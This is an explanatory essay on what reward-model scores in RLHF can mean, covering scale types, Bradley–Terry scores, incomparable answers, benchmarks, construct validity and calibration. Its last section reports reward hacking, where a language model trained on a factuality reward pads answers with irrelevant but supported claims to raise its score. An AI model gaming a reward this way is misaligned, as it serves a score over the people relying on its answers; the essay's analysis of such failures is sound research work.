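In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how someone could change all the numbers on them without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses length as an example, since inches and centimetres represent it equally well. Converting between them multiplies every number by the same amount, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Length therefore has a *ratio scale*, which permits only multiplication by a positive constant.

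Celsius and Fahrenheit are *interval scales*. They put zero in different places, so converting between them requires adding a constant as well as multiplying. In Celsius, 20° is twice the number for 10°, but the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. For this reason, *Measurement and Measurement Theory* holds that it isn't meaningful to call one day "n times as warm" as another on these scales. Comparisons of differences still hold after conversion. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

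On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the numbers matters. The Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 (talc) to 10 (diamond) by which can scratch which. Any other numbers in the same order would record the scratches just as well, so the size of the difference between two numbers means nothing. This limitation comes from the scratch test rather than hardness itself, because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, other tests put hardness on a ratio scale.

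Under Stevens's approach, a statement about numbers is meaningful only if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. Critics have objected that numbers have no inherent scale type, because the permitted changes depend on what people use the numbers for. This is true of reward model scores, so a developer has to check each use of a score separately.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose a reward model gives the two answers about the dose 1.2 and 0.4, and gives the two goldfish poems 3.0 and 2.5. It would be natural to conclude that both poems are better responses to their prompt than either answer about the dose is to its own. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and judges normally compare answers to the same prompt. A developer could add 5 to both dose scores without changing any prediction:

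| Change to the dose scores | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that a judge chooses A | A's score divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| Add 5 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.69 | 1.1 |
| Double | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 3.0 |

The training penalty is the same in the first two rows, so comparisons between dose answers can't favour one row over the other, however many are collected. A trained model returns numbers for both prompts, but the training data doesn't determine how the two sets of numbers relate. "A scored three times as high as B" is also meaningless, since adding 5 to both scores makes it false without changing the penalty.

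A reward model's score can be misleading on its own. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores from its best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on RewardBench. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Scores from different reward models also aren't comparable. To compare how several reward models treated the same answers, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) first converted the scores for each prompt into ranks.

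Adding a constant to the scores for one prompt doesn't change the difference between two assistants' average scores if both answer the same prompts, because it raises both averages equally. If they answer different prompts, the difference may come entirely from such constants.

Doubling the scores, by contrast, changes the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83, so it isn't a permitted change for anyone who uses the scores to predict choices. Differences between scores therefore have a meaning. A difference of 0.8 means the odds of a judge choosing A are e^0.8 to 1, or about 2.2 to 1. The difference is the logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds.

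Judges' choices can test these log-odds. If A beats B by 0.8 and B beats C by 0.8, A should beat C by 1.6, so about 83 judges in 100 should choose A over C. If only 70 do, no set of three scores fits all the choices, so at least one difference between scores will predict the wrong proportion.

#### Log-odds are not amounts of goodness

Even when the predictions are right, a larger difference in scores needn't mean a larger difference in quality. Suppose two answers about the dose are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. If 95 judges in 100 choose the one without it, the difference in scores is about 2.9. If only 69 in 100 choose the safe dose over the overdose, because the others don't check the number, the difference is 0.8. The spelling mistake then lowers the score more than three times as much as the overdose does, although the mistake hardly matters to the parent.

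The scores would measure amounts of quality if judges' accuracy depended only on the difference in quality between two answers. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) makes a similar assumption, that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the true difference is larger. This is reasonable for judges who estimate the lengths of two lines. It fails for the spelling mistake and the overdose because a serious fault can be harder to see than a small one.

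### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers often don't need to know the sizes of differences between scores. If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any set of scores in the same order gives her the same answer, so she could square positive scores, take their logarithms or replace them with ranks. They propose a requirement called *order consistency*, which a reward model meets if, for any two prompt-and-answer pairs, it gives the higher score to the one with the higher true reward. The learned scores may then be any increasing function of the true ones. The choice of function could alter the predicted choice probabilities, but Sun and colleagues say that it won't affect the result of optimisation.

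A simpler way to train a reward model is to have a program label each answer separately as a winner or a loser and learn to predict the label. An answer's score is its predicted log-odds of winning. Because the program learns how often an answer wins in general, the difference between two scores no longer gives the odds that a judge would choose one answer over the other.

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two of Anthropic's datasets. They used a "golden" reward model in place of human judges and added errors to its choices. They used each newly trained model to pick the best of 500 answers, then scored the chosen answers with the golden model. The simpler method generally did better than Bradley–Terry, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the choices were wrong.

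They also found that comparisons between answers to *different* prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. Such comparisons could in principle fix the constants that comparisons within a prompt leave open. But the golden model gives every answer a number, so it can always rank a poem against a medical answer, while a person asked to compare them might not know what the question meant. And if the golden model was itself trained only on comparisons within prompts, nothing in its training data supports its rankings between prompts.

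#### Where size still matters

Sun and colleagues make their claim about order for methods that select from samples and for certain one-step decision problems, and they tested only the selection of the best answer. Ordinary RLHF is different because of its penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

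(original probability) × e^(score/β)

If A and B were equally likely at the start and β is 1, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 make A 2.2 times as likely as B. If those are the only two answers, the language model gives A 69 percent of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 83 percent, as would halving the penalty. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. So this kind of training depends on the differences between scores, including differences that come only from how easily judges notice a fault. Malik and colleagues also cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on a prompt affect training.

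If a reward model's scores are correct only in their order, they can't support most statements about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one assistant's answers to two prompts score 0 and 4, while another's score 1.5 and 1.5. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. If the developer takes the square root of every score, the order of the four answers stays the same, but the averages become 1 and 1.22, so the second assistant is now ahead. On an ordinal scale, therefore, neither assistant objectively has the better average. A developer who justifies a training method by saying that only the order matters can't also cite a half-point rise in average reward as an amount of improvement.

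### Ratings or comparisons

A developer who wants scores with a fixed meaning could ask judges to rate each answer on its own. A 4 for "perfectly helpful" and a 3 for "mostly helpful" are then on the same scale, even when the answers are to different prompts. Wang and colleagues, mainly at Nvidia, collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of answers to find out which produced better reward models.

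Wang and colleagues paid three to five annotators to judge each pair of answers. The annotators first rated both answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could mark both answers as too poor to compare, but they couldn't call them equally good, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal judgments.

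Preferences and helpfulness ratings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in ratings. But in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal ratings, the annotators consistently preferred one answer. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons reveal finer differences than a five-point scale can record.

That is probably right for some pairs, but consistent choices may also partly reflect the instructions, which told annotators to prefer the shorter of two answers they found otherwise equal. Annotators also chose the second answer more often than the first (41.6 to 36.5 percent), and the gap was proportionally larger among slight preferences. The second answers may have been better on average, but some annotators may have favoured whichever answer they read last.

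The reward models performed almost equally well on RewardBench. A model that learned to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. When Wang and colleagues started Bradley–Terry training from the ratings model, the resulting model scored 93.7, or 94.1 after a further adjustment. They conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information in it.

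The formats still differ in what the scores can mean. The ratings model usually returns numbers between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every answer below 3, whatever the prompt. With Bradley–Terry scores, she can only discard the lower-scoring answers to each prompt. But training on ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although the annotators only placed answers in ordered categories. Moving from "mostly" to "perfectly" helpful may matter much more or much less than the other steps, and one annotator may give a 3 where another would give a 4.

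#### Counting strong preferences more heavily

To train the Bradley–Terry model that scored 92.7, Wang and colleagues multiplied the training penalty by 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. A version without these weights scored 91.5.

The weights change what the scores predict. Suppose annotators compare a formal and a casual answer in each of many similar pairs. They find the formal answer much better in half the pairs and the casual one slightly better in the other half. Ordinary training gives both styles the same score. Weighted training counts each strong preference three times, as if the formal style had won three comparisons for every one it lost. It therefore scores the formal style about 1.1 higher and predicts that it will win 75 percent of the time, although it actually wins half the time. The weighted scores may be more useful to someone who cares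 about strength of preference, but the difference between two scores no longer gives the log-odds that one answer will be chosen over the other.

### Answers that are neither better, worse nor equal

All these scales assume that, for any two answers to a prompt, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang, in work since the 1990s, argued that neither is true of some pairs of options.

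Their main argument involves a small improvement. A careful reader may judge that neither the goldfish poem in neat couplets nor the looser, funnier one is better. The poet then repairs a weak rhyme in the couplets, which makes them slightly better than before. If the two original poems had been exactly equal, the repaired couplets would also have to be better than the looser poem, just as adding a gram to one of two equal weights makes it heavier than the other. But the reader may still think that neither the repaired couplets nor the looser poem is better. If she is right, the original poems weren't equal.

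No single score can represent these judgements. Suppose one poem scores higher than another exactly when it is better:

1. Neither the original couplets nor the looser poem is better, so they have the same score.
2. The repaired couplets are better than the original couplets, so they score higher than the original couplets.
3. The repaired couplets therefore also score higher than the looser poem, although they aren't better than it.

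Treating small score differences as ties doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer counts one poem as better only if its score is more than 0.2 higher. Scores of 0 for the original couplets, 0.15 for the looser poem and 0.3 for the repaired couplets would then fit the case. But no scores fit if the poet makes a second small improvement and the reader still doesn't think the couplets are better than the looser poem. Each improvement must add more than 0.2, so the final version must score more than 0.4 above the original. Both versions must also be within 0.2 of the looser poem, so they can't be more than 0.4 apart. The same contradiction arises with any threshold.

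If the developer scores polish and wit separately, and calls one poem better than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one, she can represent every judgement in the example, which she can't do with a single score. The repaired couplets beat the original on polish and match it on wit, but score lower than the looser poem on wit. If she adds the two scores together, the problem returns because she has a single score again.

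#### What training does with such judgements

Suppose judges split evenly between the looser poem and either version of the couplets, but 90 in 100 choose the repaired couplets over the original. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of these three comparisons scores the looser poem about 0.58 above the original couplets and 0.58 below the repaired ones. It predicts that 64 judges in 100 would choose the repaired couplets over the looser poem, when only 50 do, and that 76 would choose them over the original, when 90 do. Someone reading the scores would conclude that the repaired couplets are the best of the three poems, though few of the judges may accept that ranking.

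Training data often leaves out the pairs that would show the problem. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22 percent of pairs whose preferences averaged to zero, because they expected these pairs to add noise. Some of these pairs may have contained equally good answers, some may have divided the annotators, and some may have contained answers that were neither equally good nor better or worse than each other. The annotators had no options for recording these distinctions.

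#### Incomparable or on a par

Raz called such options incommensurate and thought that reason doesn't rank them. Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but she thinks people can still compare them. She calls them *on a par*.

Her argument for this starts from a very bad version of the looser poem, which is clearly worse than the couplets. Someone then improves it in small steps until it becomes the actual looser poem. Chang finds it implausible that a single small improvement could turn two comparable poems into incomparable ones. If none does, the finished poem is comparable with the couplets, so there must be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Critics answer that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet heaps exist. The argument gives parity some support but isn't decisive.

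#### Uncertainty and vagueness

Other philosophers accept that the reader hesitates but deny that this reveals a fourth relation. On one view, the looser poem is better, worse or equal, and the reader can't tell which. The choices in the example can't rule this out. The poems might be equal in quality, and repairing a rhyme might improve the couplets so little that the judges' other reasons for choosing between the poems obscure the improvement, even though nearly everyone notices it when the two versions of the couplets are side by side.

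Chang replies that people hesitate even when they seem to know everything relevant. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea might taste better to her than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. It would be strange to tell her that one of the drinks does taste better to her and she has failed to notice.

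John Broome proposed that "better than" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with a little hair. On his view, it is neither true nor false that the looser poem is better. A single score then makes the vague word precise, as a 150-word limit does for "brief". The choice is partly arbitrary, but nobody can show that it is mistaken. Chang objects that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation without losing anything, but someone choosing between two careers still seems to face a real question after stipulating what "better" means.

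I think vagueness is the simpler explanation for the poems, since people use "better poem" loosely and a developer can adopt a more precise standard without obvious loss. Parity is more persuasive when the competing values are important and clear, as when a patient must choose between a longer life and a less painful one. The right response to a narrow difference in scores also depends on which explanation is correct. If the judges don't know which answer is better, more careful judges might be able to tell. If "better" is vague, the developer can choose a more precise standard and say that she has done so. If the answers are on a par, neither more evidence nor a definition would make one of them better, and a reward model should leave the choice between them open.

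The answer with the overdose is still worse than the safe one on any of these views, and slightly better wording wouldn't make anyone hesitate to rank it lower.

### The "Ties" test in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 includes a test, called Ties, of whether reward models treat plainly equal answers alike. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts with help from language models. One prompt, "Name a color of the rainbow", has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones, and there is no reason to prefer "red" to "green".

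A single-number reward model will almost never give two different answers the same score, so Malik and colleagues don't require equal scores. They combine two measures: whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose a model gives the correct answers "red" and "violet" 2.0 and 1.5, and the incorrect answer "brown" 0.3. The correct answers are 0.5 apart, and the lower one is 1.2 above the incorrect one, so the model passes on both measures. If "red" scored 4.0 instead, the order would be the same, but the correct answers would be 2.5 apart, which is more than 1.2, so the model would fail on the second measure. Adding a constant to all the scores or doubling them can't change the result on the second measure, but replacing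 them with other numbers in the same order can. The second measure therefore makes sense only for someone who treats the sizes of the differences as meaningful.

Those differences can affect an assistant's behaviour. If an assistant starts out equally likely to say "red" or "violet" and is trained with the drift penalty described earlier, with β set to 1, a difference of 0.5 would make it say "red" 1.6 times as often as "violet". A difference of 2.5 would make it say "red" about 12 times as often. Malik and colleagues designed the measure so that training would push a language model more strongly towards correct answers than towards one favourite among them.

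The models with the best overall results weren't always the best at this:

| Reward model | Average of all six parts | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

Differences of a few points mean little with 102 prompts, but the gap between 67 and 90 is too large to dismiss. Model size seems to help. Malik and colleagues trained two versions of the language model Tulu as reward models on the same data, and the one with 70 billion parameters scored 83.1 on Ties, against 60.6 for the one with 8 billion. The training data can matter as much. A model based on Qwen 7B scored 62.4 with one collection of preferences, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both.

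The colours are equal because the prompt sets a criterion that each fully meets. The goldfish poems aren't tied in that way, and a high score on Ties isn't evidence that a model would score them properly. Before anyone could add such poems to the test, people would have to agree on whether a good reward model should score them equally. The small improvement to the couplets shows why even equal scores might be wrong.

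## Testing whether the score tracks its target

If a developer announces that her reward model "measures quality", nobody can test the claim, because nobody knows what would count against it. To make it measurable, she has to supply five things:

1. A target, such as what certain people would choose or whether an answer matches an official table.
2. The judges, the prompts and the kinds of answers that the claim covers.
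3. A scale on which the statement has meaning. A claim about which answer ranks higher needs only an order, but a claim about odds needs differences.
4. A way to find the claim wrong that doesn't use the score.
5. A stated error, meaning how far the true figure may plausibly be from the reported one.

With invented figures, the claims for the three running cases might read as follows:

- *Dose:* "We took 500 questions from parents about fever medicine, each with two answers, only one of which gave an amount within the official range for the child's weight. The model scored that answer higher 97 percent of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Two pharmacists checked the amounts without seeing the scores."
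- *Jokes:* "The model scored one wedding joke 0.8 above another, which predicts that 69 percent of adults in this country would find the lower-scoring joke more offensive. In a random sample of 500 adults who hadn't seen the scores, 67 percent did, give or take 4 points."
- *Poems:* "In 200 pairs of short comic poems, most of a panel of 15 experienced readers preferred the higher-scoring poem 75 percent of the time, give or take 6 points. The readers didn't see the scores."

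The margins cover only chance variation in which questions, adults or pairs the developer drew, not a misprint in the official table or a panel with unusual tastes. The developer can easily break the fourth condition without noticing. For example, if she checks her model against a second reward model trained on the same comparisons, the two may agree because they share the same mistakes.

None of these claims contains the word "better". To say that her score measures helpfulness or quality, a developer has to connect such results to something she can't observe directly.

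### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same problem because they can't check an anxiety questionnaire against anxiety itself, the way they can check one ruler against another. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) describes construct validity as whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. There are two main accounts of what that requires.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that an attribute such as anxiety gets its meaning from a network of expected relations, some of which researchers can observe. For helpfulness, a developer might expect users who receive helpful answers to ask fewer follow-up questions. She might also expect the score to rise when an expert corrects an error, stay the same when someone adds flattery, and agree more closely with other measures of helpfulness than with length. Each relation that holds supports her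 reading of the score. If one fails, researchers have to work out whether the score doesn't measure helpfulness, her theory of helpfulness is wrong, or the experiment was faulty.

This account lets a developer start with a rough idea and improve it, but a score can show the expected relations while measuring the wrong attribute. Suppose the writers who state safe doses also format their answers neatly. A score that responds only to formatting will then show most of the relations the developer expects of a score for accuracy.

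Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a stricter account in 2004. On their view, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. A developer can apply this standard to the dose by changing "5 ml" to "50 ml", leaving every other word alone, and checking whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the score wasn't responding to the dose, no matter how strongly the two were correlated in her data.

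On the stricter account, whether a score can be a valid measure of quality depends on the dispute about value. If the error theory is true, there is no objective quality for a score to measure. If naturalists are right, quality consists of facts about what meets people's needs, and those facts could affect a score. Many non-naturalists think that value has no causal powers of its own, in which case a reward model could rank every answer correctly and still not be a valid measure of value. They can reply that value depends on ordinary features, which do affect the score, but then the model measures those features, and somebody still has to judge that they make an answer good.

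A developer can avoid this dispute by using the stricter standard for narrow attributes, such as whether a dose is safe, and the network for broader ones, such as helpfulness. But a score that passes every test in the network can be called "helpfulness" only as the network defines the word.

### Claims that mix fact and value

Many useful claims about reward models are partly factual and partly evaluative. For example, researchers can test whether parents get more helpful answers from an assistant trained on a given score, but to design the test they must first decide what counts as helping a parent.

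Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, calls these *mixed claims*. A mixed claim states a causal or statistical relation in which at least one term presupposes a value judgement. Her examples come from the study of well-being. A researcher who says that a policy raises well-being relies on a view of what a good life involves. Researchers could replace "well-being" with "score on this questionnaire", but they would no longer be answering the question people had asked.

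In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), Alexandrova argues that mixed claims can be objective if researchers make hidden value judgements explicit, check whether the result depends on disputed ones, and consult the people the research affects. These steps guard against researchers imposing their own values or failing to notice that they have any.

The claim about parents does well under these rules if "helpful" means that parents give a safe dose and know when to call a doctor. Hardly anyone disputes those aims, and a developer can ask parents and doctors whether she has left anything out. The claim "This model picks the better poem" does badly because the result depends on how much weight a reader gives to polish and wit.

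Alexandrova's objectivity is weaker than objective correctness. Her rules make a result defensible to people with different values, but they don't make it right regardless of anyone's standards. A realist would add that everyone consulted might be wrong. Consultation can also miss the person with the most at stake, who in the dose example is a small child.

### Accuracy and the true reward

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. Its accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the answer the judges chose.

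In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a more ambitious, formal definition of accuracy as the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as an unknown "ground truth reward", which they assume lies behind people's preferences. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise uses the difference between two "true" rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula.

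It is convenient to assume that the judges' choices are noisy readings of a single quantity, the "true reward", because the model's ranking of two answers is then either correct or incorrect. But nothing in the data shows that this quantity exists. If the judges like different jokes, the "true reward" is at best a summary of their tastes. Low accuracy also doesn't always mean that a model predicts badly. If, in each pair, 69 of 100 judges choose the same answer, even a perfect forecaster will match a randomly selected judge only 69 percent of the time.

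Since nobody has access to the true reward, Razin and colleagues used another reward model, ArmoRM, in its place. They relabelled a set of comparisons with ArmoRM's preferences and trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers. They also built a model with perfect accuracy by taking ArmoRM's scores and squeezing them together without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the mixtures:

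| Reward model | Variance of its scores | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on answers from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

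A claim about a reward model's accuracy has to specify which answers it covers, as the last two columns show. In one column, the model trained on the dataset's answers scores 13 points higher than the one trained on the language model's answers. In the other, it scores 7 points lower. A reward model can therefore score higher than another on a public benchmark but be worse at judging the answers it will have to score when the language model is trained.

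#### Accurate but slow to teach

Razin and colleagues then trained a small language model with each reward model and measured how much its answers improved, as scored by ArmoRM. The squeezed reward model, though perfectly accurate, improved the answers much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect reward models improved them more than ArmoRM itself did.

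Training responds to differences between scores. If the answers that a language model is likely to give score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, training will only weakly favour one over another, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues proved that the minimum time for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum by ten.

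After one pass, improvement measured by ArmoRM correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. When training continued, improvement with inaccurate reward models stopped sooner and could reverse. If a developer only generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

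*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already noted that developers often don't need a perfectly accurate reward model to get a good language model. People may call a reward model good because its scores are accurate or because it trains a language model well, and together these results show that the two can differ. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a language model more slowly than one that gets many pairs wrong. So a successful training run is weak evidence that the reward model's verdicts were correct.

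### Testing against two targets

A developer can learn more by testing the same reward model against both preference and correctness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this called Preference Proxy Evaluations. According to the project's summary, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, one part contains 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The other part contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled answers that can be checked for correctness.

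The two parts test different interpretations of a score. Good results on the first part are evidence that a model's scores predict which answers Arena visitors choose, while good results on the second are evidence that the higher-scoring answer is more often correct.

Frick and colleagues also wanted to know which test results predict success in training. They trained language models with different reward models, let people on a large public platform compare the results, and treated their preferences as the ground truth. This is reasonable for a company that wants a popular assistant, but it means that even the correctness tests were judged by how well they predict popularity. In the dose example, a developer should instead ask how far popularity can be trusted as a sign of correctness.

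Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, doubts that general benchmarks can compare all reward models. Whether an assistant should refuse a request often depends on the company's policy and the product. A children's tutor and a tool for toxicologists should handle a question about lethal doses differently, so the same reward model can't be right for both. Gehrmann concludes that reward models tied to such policies aren't comparable. The objection is weaker for narrow criteria, such as whether a sum is correct.

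### Calibration

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is. If a reward model's scores are meant to be probabilities, a developer can test its *calibration*, meaning whether, for example, outcomes it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested whether reward-model scores track correctness on RewardBench 2, where most prompts have one correct answer and three incorrect ones. They turned the four scores into probabilities with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, so that scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. They then sorted the probabilities into ten groups by size and compared the average probability in each group with the share of those answers that were correct. If the average probability in a group is 60 percent but only 45 percent of the answers are correct,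 the group's gap is 15 points. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. This link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake in mathematics can make a whole answer wrong, so looking nearly right is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.

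Good calibration alone proves little. A model that gave every answer a 25 percent chance would have no calibration error on this test, because one answer in four is correct, but it would be useless for choosing between answers.

The test also compares the model's probabilities with the benchmark's correct answers rather than with how often people choose each answer. Suppose the safe dose is always correct, but only 31 judges in 100 choose it over a tidier answer that recommends an overdose. A model that gives the safe answer a 99 percent chance is well calibrated for predicting which answer is correct but badly calibrated for predicting which one the judges choose. A developer who calls her model "calibrated" therefore has to say which she means.

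### Stability under repetition and rewording

A score can't track anything closely if it changes while the answer stays the same. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 language models to rate answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each, with some randomness in how the models chose their words. The most consistent models gave their own most common rating 70 to 80 percent of the time, and the least consistent 40 to 50 percent.

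The ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, one version of Llama with 70 billion parameters gave the higher rating to the answer that GPT-4 preferred in only 50.1 percent of pairs, and it rated both answers the same in another 42.5 percent. Girrbach and colleagues reduced both problems by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model gives 4 a probability of 60 percent and 5 a probability of 40 percent, the score is 4.4 every time.

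That removes the randomness but not any steady bias. An ordinary reward model returns the same number for the same text, so its developer has to test stability by changing something that shouldn't matter. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, do this with ten kinds of change, including typing errors and differences in style. For each pair of answers, they calculate the probability that the reward model assigns to the preferred one before and after the change. They report a weakness only if the average drop is unlikely to be due to chance and is larger than a margin the user chooses. The margin is necessary because a large enough test will detect a drop too small to matter. They also correct for running ten tests, since ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would raise at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time.

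This comes close to a stated error, but Zang and colleagues define the margin as a drop in probability, while their decision rule compares it with the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. Drops that average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02 give a ratio of 1. Drops that average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40 give 0.25, so the smaller loss of confidence looks four times as serious.

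The wording of the question can matter more than any of these changes. Hung asked eight language models about 15 outcomes that might affect them, such as shutdown, in five question formats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 12.4 percent of the variance that distinguished one model from another carried over between formats, and the remaining 87.6 percent was specific to particular combinations of model, format and outcome. In simulations where format had no effect, the second figure exceeded 36.5 percent only one time in twenty. Hung's study was a short independent project about models' stated preferences and didn't involve reward scores. But a developer who uses a generative reward model could copy the design by having the model judge the same answers under several wordings of the same rubric.

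### Labels and reasons

Some reward models combine several labelled scores into a total. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as their ground truth, combines 19, including helpfulness, safety and verbosity, with weights that depend on the prompt. Each label names the quality that the developers trained a component to predict, but the component may not measure that quality. This is true even when the total is accurate, because errors in the components can cancel out.

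The best test uses pairs of answers that differ in one quality and are nearly equal in the others. In an informal, unreviewed test of ArmoRM, the verbosity component scored the wordier answer higher in 95 percent of 200 pairs. The helpfulness component scored the more helpful answer higher in 67 percent, compared with 72 percent for the engagement component and 71 percent for the safety component. Differences of 4 or 5 points could be chance, but the helpfulness component should have been clearly ahead. It seems to respond to something that several of the components share.

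The choice of test data also matters. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's data, the helpfulness component scored the chosen answer higher only 43 percent of the time. In some of those pairs, the judge had chosen the less harmful answer, and even a component that tracked helpfulness perfectly would often score the rejected answer higher there. The low figure therefore doesn't by itself show that the component fails to track helpfulness.

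Matching verdicts may rest on different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked human annotators and seven language models for verdicts on 500 short moral questions. In three of the five areas of ethics covered, the annotators and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. The three leading models matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of the questions.

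To compare reasons, the researchers divided the number of principles that both annotators chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one cites harm and dishonesty and the other cites harm and disrespect, the overlap is one third. On everyday moral questions, the average overlap between people and models was 0.35. Machidon and colleagues take such results to show that matching verdicts can be falsely reassuring. However, the average overlap between one person and another was only 0.42, so people disagreed with each other about reasons nearly as much as they disagreed with models. The leading models overlapped with one another much more, at 0.69.

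The reasons a language model gives for its verdict may not be what produced it, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. For a reward model, changing one feature of an answer at a time is a better test. One model may prefer the answer with the safe dose because the dose is safe, and another because the answer is longer. The two models will agree whenever the safe answer is longer, so a developer will see the difference only when she tests a longer answer that contains an overdose.

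### What training against a score exposes

Training a language model to raise a score is a harsh test of the score, because the model learns to produce whatever scores highly, including kinds of answers the developer hadn't thought to check. When the score rises but the answers don't improve by the developer's own standard, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods for making language models more factual. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they applied each method to the same language model, none improved substantially on the untrained version. The researchers blame the rewards, which favour length, brevity or format more than factual accuracy.

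One method, FactGRPO, breaks an answer into separate claims and searches for evidence for each. Its reward is a formula combined with a language model's judgement, not a model trained on comparisons. With the published settings it is:

reward = S / (1 + T) + a term for relevance

Here T is the number of claims and S is the number that evidence supports. If an answer about a child's medicine makes four claims, all supported, the first term is 4/5, or 0.80. Adding 16 true statements about the manufacturer's history raises the term to 20/21, or about 0.95, although the parent now has to search for the dose. The relevance term should prevent this, but Amatya and colleagues found that it had little influence. In biographies written by the trained model, the average reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, and 36 percent of the biographies contained at least one such claim.

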